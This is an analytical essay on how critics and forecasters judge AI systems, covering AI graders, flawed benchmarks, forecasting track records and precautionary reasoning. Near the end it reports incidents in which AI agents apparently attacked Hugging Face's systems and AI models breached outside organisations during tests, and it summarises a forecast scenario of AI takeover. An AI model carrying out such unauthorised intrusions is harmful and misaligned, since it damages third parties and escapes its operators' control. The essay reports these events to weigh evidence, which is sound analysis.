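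Mars's main example is the physicists and mathematicians who built financial models before the 2008 crash. Physics and finance used much the same equations, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to a model. Mars lists three conditions that make the error more likely: shared terms that make different processes look alike, pressure for a quick answer, and slow or unclear feedback.

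The rest of the paper concerns AI, especially *mixture-of-experts* models. These contain many subnetworks, known as experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Mars imagines someone asking, "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" The question might be about fishing, but "net" and "load" are also computing terms, so the router might send it to a subnetwork specialised in computer science, which would produce a fluent answer about network traffic.

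Mars writes that the human mechanisms "map directly onto" the failures of these models. This argument draws a conclusion about one field from another that resembles it, so the theory applies to its own method. The resemblance may hide a difference in causes, as it did for the physicists.

The word "expert" is a good candidate for the shared vocabulary Mars warns about. A human expert has studied a subject, but an "expert" subnetwork in an AI model needn't correspond to one. In *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern in how the router in their mixture-of-experts model assigned topics to subnetworks. The routing seemed to depend more on syntax.

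Mars also uses "authority persistence" for both people and machines. In people, it comes from credentials, past success and the professional consequences of admitting ignorance. A subnetwork faces no professional consequences, and Mars attributes its confident output to training that favours fluent text and to a router that has to pick a subnetwork. These may be real problems, but they aren't the ones that affect people.

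Mars makes a similar jump in the part about humans. It cites a 1999 study by Pamela Hinds for the claim that expertise itself becomes a source of error when experts cross into another field. That study was about how well experts predict beginners' performance, not how well they reason outside their field.

In the paper's defence, Mars says that the AI examples are theoretical illustrations and that the theory still needs testing. Another argument doesn't depend on human psychology, since it is that a router chooses subnetworks by the similarity of its internal representations and has to choose some even when none is suitable. An engineer can check both points by examining how routers work. Mars also predicts, for example, that subnetworks should disagree more on questions that human specialists place on the border between two fields.

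The paper therefore makes the inference it warns against when it treats the human and machine mechanisms as identical, but not when it argues from the design of the router. The analogy with human experts is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis about AI, and is a mistake only when offered as evidence that the hypothesis is true. Since Mars reports no new experiments, readers should treat the part about AI as a conjecture. Most of them can't easily check it by reading, because the paper covers both cognitive psychology and machine learning, and Mars holds that only people who know both fields can reliably spot errors of this type.

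### AI systems that grade AI systems

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do the grading. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way, and they warn that such graders may sometimes mark a bluff as correct. Their own later experiments appear to use a model grader too. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy* reports that they put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four models and marked the answers with a grading prompt, which is an instruction to a language model. This grading is fairly easy, because the grader only has to compare each answer with a reference answer.

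Answers that make many claims and cite their sources are harder to grade. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a benchmark with questions about law, research, medicine and programming. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases. On the research questions, web search reduced the share of nonexistent or wrong references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of answers still made claims that the cited source didn't support. To find such claims, a grader has to read and understand the source.

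Suppose an AI grader reports a failure rate of 30%. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its *specificity* is the share of good answers that it passes. The observed rate consists of the failures it catches and the good answers it wrongly fails:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true}).$$

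Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the true rate is $0.2/0.7$, or about 29%. The grader's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But if its specificity is 0.75, the true rate is $0.05/0.55$, or about 9%, and roughly three quarters of the answers it failed were good. Like the critic who was right in only 31% of her disagreements with an expert, a grader can have a respectable overall record and still be wrong about most of the answers it fails.

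Researchers therefore need a good estimate of the grader's specificity, and a small sample won't provide one. Suppose people check 40 good answers and find that the grader passed 34 of them, or 85%. Its real specificity could easily be between about 71% and 93%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true failure rate could then be between 2% and 32%.

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Each model then reflected on its failed items and tried again. Of the 256 first attempts, 59 (23%) were valid. Reflection raised the average pass rate to 44%, but in 97 of the 120 failures that the researchers categorised, the new item had the same kind of fault as the old one. They concluded that the models showed little sign of real self-correction.

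Three of the eight language models being tested also graded the items. An item failed if any grader failed it on any requirement. This rule catches most bad items but also rejects many good ones. Suppose each grader catches 80% of bad items and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would catch over 99% of the bad items but pass only $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the good ones. The true failure rate for first attempts would then be about 69%, not the reported 77%. If each grader wrongly failed 30% of good items, the true rate would be only about 34%.

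Two graduate students labelled a fifth of the items to check the model graders. Weatherhead and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The students' final labels had a kappa of 0.54 with the graders' verdicts. The students had a kappa of 0.55 with each other before discussing their differences, so the graders agreed with the students about as well as the students initially agreed with each other.

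But a kappa doesn't show which way the disagreements went, so it can't go into the correction formula. If the graders failed 77% of items and the labels were only pass or fail, a kappa of 0.54 is compatible with a failure rate of about 55% to 90% by the students' labels, so most first attempts probably did fail.

The finding about repeated faults is less secure. If a grader wrongly classifies a certain kind of question as copied, it will probably fail the second attempt for the same reason as the first. The grader's repeated error would then look like a repeated error by the model. Correcting the failure rate wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to look at the pairs of items.

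Weatherhead and colleagues could give a principled reason for exempting their graders from the study's conclusion. They say that models do worst on open-ended tasks, and much of the grading is closed, such as deciding whether an item matches one on a list. This reason is weaker for the check on whether a trick question already exists elsewhere, because the graders had no complete list and relied on what they had learned in training. The researchers argue that popular riddles appear many times in training text, so models are likely to recognise them. Someone could at least test this claim without assuming the study's conclusion.

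A researcher with no such exemption can still apply the finding to itself. Suppose a model grades its own answers and fails 30% of them, and that it makes mistakes in grading at the same rate, $x$, as in answering. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the observed rate consists of bad answers that it catches and good answers that it fails:

$$0.3 = x(1-x) + (1-x)x = 2x(1-x).$$

The equation has two solutions for the failure rate, about 18% and 82%. The researcher should therefore not report a failure rate of 30%. If she has other grounds for thinking that the model is usually right, her best estimate is 18%. The claim that the model makes mistakes becomes weaker but does not cancel itself out.

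The assumption of independence could easily fail. The error that leads a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to mark that answer correct. It would then miss real failures, and the true failure rate could be higher than the one it reports. As with the judge whose bias should have led her to clear her colleagues, a negative verdict is stronger evidence when the grader tends to be lenient, provided that it doesn't also fail many good answers.

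### Tests that fail their own standard

The engineer may use no AI and still apply a standard that her own test doesn't meet. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The tests used four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

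The models did well on puzzles of moderate size, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how the models reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the language model Claude Opus as a co-author. The reply's most damaging objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle. Pairs, each made up of a person and their protector, have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's protector unless their own is there. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures,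 so a model that correctly declared the puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

A critic who distrusts Claude, the AI system that helped to write this objection, can still check it. With six pairs, the twelve people and the boat can each be on either bank, so there are at most $2^{13}$, or 8,192, arrangements. An ordinary program can search them all in moments.

The objection about the Tower of Hanoi was weaker. Lawsen argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so fifteen disks need 32,767, and a lack of space could explain failures on the largest puzzles. But the models were already failing at around eight to ten disks, where the solution has between 255 and 1,023 moves and would have fitted. Lawsen later said that he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The reply had also failed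 to meet its own standard, but its point about the river crossing was still correct.

The reply also reported that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. Whether this counts as success depends on what the test was for. A person who knows the method would probably also slip somewhere while writing out a thousand moves by hand, so people and models may fail for the same reason. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who defended the Apple study, answered that people build computers to do what people can't do reliably. That is a fair reason to want better machines, but it doesn't show that the models fail to reason, unless people who lose track after several hundred moves also fail to reason.

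In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the Apple study's experiments. Models still began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages to avoid running out of space. On the river crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only cases that had solutions. The Apple study's finding therefore partly held for the Tower of Hanoi, but for the river crossing it depended on errors in the test.

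Widely used benchmarks have had similar problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, and a solution passes if it satisfies a set of automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks, had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that models often failed. If the other 362 tasks had no flawed checks, the figure for all 500 would be about 16%.

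A faulty check acts like a grader with low specificity. A system that solved all 500 tasks correctly might still fail as many as 82 of the checks, and a critic would then report a failure rate of 16%. The audit also found an error that could inflate scores. Some models had been trained on some of the problems, so they might pass by reproducing memorised solutions, even where a flawed check rejected other correct solutions.

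In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI released a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem doesn't always make its official answer wrong, so this doesn't mean that 42% of the marks were wrong. But anyone who had cited low scores on the old version as proof that AI systems are bad at mathematics was relying on a test with many faulty problems. Epoch applied its standard to its own work and published the result, though it was unflattering.

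OpenAI's position was more awkward because it sells models that the benchmark is meant to measure, and the faulty checks made such models look worse. It also chose which tasks to audit by looking at failures. This is a sensible way to find checks that reject correct solutions, but it is likely to miss checks that accept wrong ones, because those solutions are marked as passes. A critic who wants to know how often the models really fail should have someone re-mark a random sample of both passes and failures.

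## Forecasts of AI failure

A supplier offers the director a five-year contract for an AI system, so he has to consider how good such systems will become as well as how good they are today. The engineer predicts that they will never write reports the director can use unchecked. The deputy is more afraid that they will become very capable and do serious damage.

A *shortfall forecast*, like the engineer's, is a prediction that AI will do less than people claim, or do it later. A *harm forecast*, like the deputy's, is a prediction that AI will seriously hurt people. The two partly conflict, because a system that loses track of a task after an hour is unlikely to seize control of anything. But both can come true. For example, a hospital might rely on a system because it believes the developer's exaggerated claims, and injure patients as a result.

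Either forecast can rest on a theory that developers are unreliable. The engineer may think they exaggerate what their systems can do because they need investors. The deputy may think they play down the dangers because a delay would cost them money. If the cause is that people shade their forecasts to suit their interests, weak reflexivity may apply to the engineer and the deputy too. A good system would embarrass an engineer who had spent years telling colleagues that AI was useless, and someone who raises money to campaign against AI gains from alarming forecasts. So the director should look for evidence that he can check without relying on the engineer or the deputy.

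Other critics blame forecasters in general. People use the popular premise that "experts have always been wrong about AI" to argue both that AI will disappoint and that it will be more dangerous than experts expect. Because the premise fits both arguments equally well, it probably gives little support to either.

### Discounting one side

Suppose developers put the chance that a new system will fail at 10%, and critics put it at 90%. "Fail" can mean falling short or causing harm, since the arithmetic is the same. Suppose also that a check of specialists' past forecasts, like Tetlock's check of political experts, found that they are right only 60% of the time when they are 90% confident.

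The critics cite this finding against the developers. If the director therefore discards the developers' forecast, he is left with only the critics' 90% forecast of failure. But the critics are specialists too, so he should treat both groups' 90% confidence as 60%. The developers' forecast of success then implies a 40% chance of failure and the critics' forecast implies a 60% chance, which average to 50%.

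He would make a milder version of the same mistake if he corrected the developers' figure and left the critics' alone. He would then average 40% and 90% and get 65%.

Ignorance doesn't always justify an estimate of 50%. Suppose the director put the chance of failure at 20% before hearing from anyone, because one in five of the company's earlier software projects had failed. If specialists are right 60% of the time whether or not a system will fail, a forecast of failure is 1.5 times as likely when the system will fail as when it won't, and a forecast of success is 1.5 times as likely when it will succeed as when it won't. If the two sides' mistakes are independent, their forecasts cancel out and he stays at 20%. General doubt about specialists makes him less certain than either side, but it doesn't favour one of them.

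A critic could justify giving her side more weight if she had more specific evidence. If critics' 90% forecasts of failure came true 80% of the time and developers' 90% forecasts of success only 60%, the corrected chances of failure would be 80% and 40%, which average 60%. She could also show that specialists all tend to expect progress too soon. If she is a specialist, her own forecast is then probably too optimistic, and the director should expect even less of AI than she does. Applying the finding to herself would strengthen her conclusion, as it did for the judge who reported that judges favour each other.

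### Devereaux on the limits of foresight

Some critics start from a limit on what anyone can foresee, not from a record of past mistakes. Devereaux (2019), in *Approaching the Singularity Behind the Veil of Incomputability*, extends Koppl's theory of experts to the *technological singularity*, a supposed period in which technology changes so fast that nobody can predict even the near future. Devereaux, an economist like Koppl, argues that an economist who wants to improve a society needs three things:

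1. *Reducibility.* There must be a model that is simpler than the society but still captures how it works.
2. *Decidability.* There must be a way to tell whether a new state of the society is better than the old one.
3. *Practical computability.* A computer must be able to run the model faster than the events themselves unfold.

She thinks societies generally fail the first of these, because people's actions interact in complicated ways instead of adding up. The problem gets worse over time, as new products and ideas create possibilities that nobody had listed. She argues that more data won't help much either, citing a proof that any large enough set of data contains regular patterns, even if the data is random. She concludes that no expert, however powerful, can predict beyond the limits of time and computation.

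She also predicts that as the singularity approaches, people will get around the state's rules piece by piece instead of reforming them, as they have already done with ride-sharing apps and cryptocurrencies. At one point she calls this inevitable. She suspects that governments will rely more on algorithms, that policy will depend less on public comment, and that it will matter less whether voters choose good representatives.

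Devereaux does not contradict herself here, because she allows that theorists can glimpse a small part of the future. She also satisfies weak reflexivity, since she grants that theorists are as short-sighted as the people they study. But it is unclear whether anyone could see the part she describes if her theory is right.

Her best defence is that people can foresee general patterns even when they can't foresee details. Friedrich Hayek, on whom she draws heavily, argued this about economics. A casino owner can't predict the next spin of the wheel, but he can predict without simulating the wheel that the casino will make money this year.

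But the casino owner can ignore the details because the spins are independent and luck averages out. Devereaux denies that people's actions average out, so she can't rely on the usual reason for thinking that patterns are easier to predict than details. Her other reason is that people will get round more rules if computers make it easier. This is plausible, but computers also make it easier for governments to catch them. She would need to know a lot about the details to say which effect will be larger.

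The economists Devereaux criticises must be allowed the same defence. A civil servant who predicts that rent control will reduce the number of flats to let is also predicting a pattern. If patterns are foreseeable, Devereaux has a weaker case against experts who advise governments, unless she can say which patterns she can foresee and they cannot.

A pattern also has to be specific enough that events could prove it wrong. Devereaux doesn't say when people will have got round the rules or how to measure how far they have. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took more of a risk in January 2018, when he predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts this as correct because the field accepted large language models as the next big thing in 2023. He had also said that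 someone had already written the key paper, and the paper he has in mind appeared in 2017. He admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

This is some evidence that an expert can foresee a pattern without foreseeing the details. But a five-year window is lenient in a field that is often excited about something new. Language models are also a product of deep learning, so a strict grader might not count them as going beyond it.

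### Records of AI forecasts

A critic who thinks forecasters are biased in one direction needs a record of their forecasts, but the older records are hard to interpret. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when machines would match human intelligence. More than a third of the predictions put this 16 to 25 years after they were made. The experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and predictions that had already failed.

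All the predicted dates for machines matching human intelligence that had passed by then were too early, but this isn't evidence that forecasters were biased towards optimism. Until machines reach that level, only forecasts that are too early can be proved wrong.

Newer studies avoid this problem by asking about the near future, where forecasters can err in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament it held in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Both groups underestimated AI. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

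The superforecasters gave the actual results on the three other questions about AI benchmarks probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If all four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all of them occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But the outcomes were closely related, since progress in AI tends to raise all such scores together, so the superforecasters' mistake was less extreme than this suggests. Even if the outcomes had been perfectly linked, though, the chance of all four could have been no higher than the 2.3% they gave the Olympiad result.

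The superforecasters had a good record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate about world politics for several years. But their record wasn't a good guide to how they would do on AI, which is the reference class problem again.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected \$3.50, but it cost \$7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

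Later forecasts of AI have often been too low as well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. No earlier model had solved more than one, but together they had solved three, so progress was much smaller when measured by the problems that at least one model could solve.

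The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent example. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest task that any system could complete 80% of the time was about an hour and a half. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The experts had expected a large gain but had probably still underestimated how soon it would come.

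In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He says that what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. This gives the engineer's theory some support, since developers did promise too much too soon, but much less than she needs to forecast that AI will never be good enough.

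Todd includes himself among the forecasters who underestimated AI progress. He forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September it had solved 94% (although Epoch had corrected the benchmark in the meantime). But his median forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. He argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the conclusion that others expected slower progress than occurred favors his earlier view. But readers can check most of his figures without relying on his judgment.

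"Almost everyone" may also be too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecasts were mostly accurate. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for a test of cybersecurity skills was 20 percentage points too low.

Together, these records count against a theory that AI forecasters always expect too much, but they don't establish that forecasters always expect too little. A bias that held for AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2026 might be one of the fragile relations Northcott describes, which hold only intermittently. The director can reasonably raise a forecast of next year's benchmark scores if the forecasters' recent predictions were too low, but he shouldn't assume that the same correction applies to a forecast for 2050.

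### Forecasters who grade themselves

Some forecasters have published grades for their own forecasts. The annual State of AI Report had graded 69 of its forecasts by 2026 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. This figure alone is little evidence of skill, because 57% would be remarkable for unlikely events but poor for events that most people expected.

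The AI Futures Project made more detailed predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon surpass people at nearly everything, and in one of its two endings they wipe out humanity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared the first part of the scenario with what had happened and estimated that progress on the things it could measure had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed.

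If that pace continued, the progress forecast for the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would take about 32 months, and the AI takeover of research would start in late 2027. The forecasters expected progress to slow as growth in computing power and staff slowed, so their adjusted estimate was mid-2028. They had already moved their forecasts later during 2025. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they have since moved them slightly earlier.

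This is a good example of self-application because the forecasters checked their own predictions and changed their forecasts when the predictions did badly. They also passed up chances to flatter themselves. Averaging all 15 predictions equally would have given 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged the categories instead. They also disclosed an error in one of their original graphs, and reported that one indicator of coding ability had moved at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph and 1.04 times the pace their model had actually implied.

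Their qualitative predictions are harder to grade. The forecasters judged most of these to be on pace, but a reader objected that they had never defined some of their terms, such as "frequent" model updates. They also graded only their predictions for 2025. They predicted a company's revenue fairly well (\$18 billion, when OpenAI reached about \$20 billion), but that is little reason to trust their account of how AI might kill everyone.

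### A sceptic's record

Brooks should be treated the same way. He has graded his 2018 predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight every year and thinks they have held up well, though he was a little too optimistic overall, even though most people had thought him pessimistic. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) judges seven more predictions before their dates have arrived. For example, he had predicted that no robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would be available before 2028. He now counts this as correct because nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks.

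Many of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". Pessimists get these right more easily, because "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2100 or never. Brooks acknowledges this. He now thinks he was wildly optimistic about people living on Mars, yet he expects to mark those predictions "not wrong" in the 2030s. The predictions in which he also gave a latest date are a better test of how well he judges speed. For example, he expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, and now accepts that this was too optimistic.

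Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened earlier than he predicted but isn't quite what people had promised. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo appears to provide one already, but Brooks objects that its cars aren't truly driverless because staff give them instructions remotely when they get stuck.

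That is a reasonable distinction, and Brooks drew attention to it himself. But he introduced the category years after making the predictions, and it can only help him. If the AI Futures Project had excused its misses by saying that progress was real but hadn't taken the expected form, he would probably have objected. In a fair comparison, someone else would apply the same rules to both.

Brooks's record also mostly concerns machines that have to work in streets, homes and space. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on hydrogen plants, so Brooks may be right to expect little from household robots while other sceptics are wrong about software. Todd notes that when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress in mathematics that AI has since made, Gary Marcus called the forecast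 "pure fantasy". Marcus was badly wrong, but an opponent chose this example, so it doesn't show how often he is wrong.

The director therefore has to ask which standard AI is expected to fail to meet. Recent records give him some reason to expect software to improve faster than the engineer thinks, but less reason to expect companies to reorganise their work around it as quickly.

### Precaution

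These records are less useful for judging forecasts of harm. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were about the near future and how likely they thought various disasters were by 2100. So the director can't tell whose disaster forecasts to believe by picking the people who were right about benchmarks.

People who warn of harm can accept that general doubt about specialists doesn't favour their forecast and still argue that it counts against going ahead with a powerful AI system. A developer who releases such a system because its specialists consider it safe is relying on their judgment. If nobody's judgment on such matters is any good, the developer has a reason not to rely on it.

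Suppose a release brings a benefit $B$ if it goes well and a loss $L$ if it goes badly, and that waiting brings neither. If the chance of its going badly is $p$, releasing the system is better on average than waiting only if

$$(1-p)B > pL, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{L}{B} < \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The developers originally estimated a 10% chance of failure, and at that figure they should release the system unless the loss would be at least nine times the benefit. This threshold drops to 1.5 times the benefit after the director corrects their estimate to 40%, and the loss only has to equal the benefit at the overall average of 50%. If the possible loss is very large, a developer should wait in all three cases. The critics therefore don't need their 90% estimate to argue for waiting in such cases, and this argument doesn't justify returning to that estimate.

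I think the argument is sound, but it assumes that waiting is safe. A delay might postpone a medical treatment or let a less careful rival get ahead, and anyone who says it would do neither is also making a forecast. If poor judgment is a reason against every action whose safety depends on judgment, it can also be a reason against a ban.

The two usually differ in whether people can undo a mistake. A developer that holds a model back can release it next year, but once it has let the public download the model, it can't recall the copies. People can see that without being good forecasters. The argument therefore works best against irreversible steps. It has less force against a small trial that the developer can stop, because the developer can then correct some of its specialists' errors instead of relying on them to be right beforehand.

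The argument also needs some reason to think that a disaster is possible. If the director had put the chance at one in a million before consulting anyone, and the specialists' forecasts cancelled out, he would still put it at one in a million. For the argument to work, the loss would then have to be about a million times the benefit. People can imagine a loss that large for almost any action, including a ban on AI. So those who warn of harm need evidence that the danger is more than imaginary, and that evidence can't depend on their being good forecasters.

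Incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 provide some evidence of AI failure. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an attack on its systems in July, and OpenAI later concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Someone who thinks that all AI experts are hopeless at prediction can still accept these reports, because they describe past events and OpenAI and Anthropic had little to gain by inventing them.

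The break-ins make it harder to maintain that AI systems are too weak to do unauthorised damage, but they don't provide a probability of catastrophe. Anyone who extrapolates from a few break-ins to the end of civilisation is making a forecast, and the earlier doubts apply to it too.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People who warn of harm may also object to being scored at all. If others heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the forecast looks false even though it had the effect the forecaster hoped for. For example, the wheat forecast led growers to plant less, which prevented the predicted glut.

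Harel discusses the conditions that Buck set for such cases. Three of them are useful for testing an excuse of this sort:

- The prediction would have come true if nobody had published it.
- Publishing it led people to believe something relevant.
- They acted on that belief.

Harel shows why belief matters with the example of a scientist who predicts the number of newspaper reports about scientific articles. Editors report the prediction because they think it will interest readers, without considering whether it is true. Their reports change the total, so publishing the prediction affects whether it comes true, even though nobody acted because they believed it. Similarly, if a developer cancels a dangerous system for lack of money, the person who warned about the system can't take credit for the safe outcome.

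The condition about what would otherwise have happened is the hardest to establish. After scientists warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to restrict those chemicals. Chemists can still show that the warning was sound by studying the reactions in a laboratory and measuring the chemicals in the atmosphere. The warnings that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 are more debatable. Programmers repaired many systems, and little went wrong. But little also went wrong in countries that had done much less. This is some evidence against the more alarming forecasts, although those countries may have benefited from foreign suppliers' repairs.

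A rough calculation shows how much the excuse is worth. Suppose the director thinks a warning is equally likely to be sound or mistaken. If it is sound, disaster follows 80% of the time when people ignore it and 10% of the time when they heed it. If it is mistaken, the chance is 5% either way. When people ignore the warning and nothing happens, his credence that it was sound should fall from 50% to

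$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.95} \approx 17\%.$$

When they heed it and nothing happens, his credence should be

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.95} \approx 49\%.$$

When people heed a warning, a year without a disaster is hardly any evidence against the warning and no evidence for it. If a forecaster gives ten warnings, all are heeded, and no disasters follow, that record is neither good nor bad.

Sceptics can make the same excuse. If the engineer publishes a list of tasks that models can't do, developers may train their next models on those tasks, and her forecast will look false because they acted on it. Her forecast can also be self-fulfilling if investors believe it and stop funding research. Anyone who accepts this excuse for failed warnings of harm should also accept it for failed forecasts that AI will fall short, when the evidence is as good.

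Both sides could avoid much of the trouble by stating their forecasts conditionally, for example, "If companies release systems of this kind without outside checks, there is a 20% chance of a serious attack within two years." If companies do arrange outside checks, the forecast doesn't apply, so nobody has to count it as a failure. Prediction markets refund everyone's bets in such cases.

Conditional forecasts also suit the decisions that companies and governments make, but good records for them are scarce. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The director could ask an AI forecaster whether the supplier's product will live up to its claims over the next five years. Its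 record on elections and prices would be a reason to take its answer seriously, and some evidence against the engineer's general pessimism about AI. He would have less reason to rely on its estimate of how much safer the company would be if he didn't sign.
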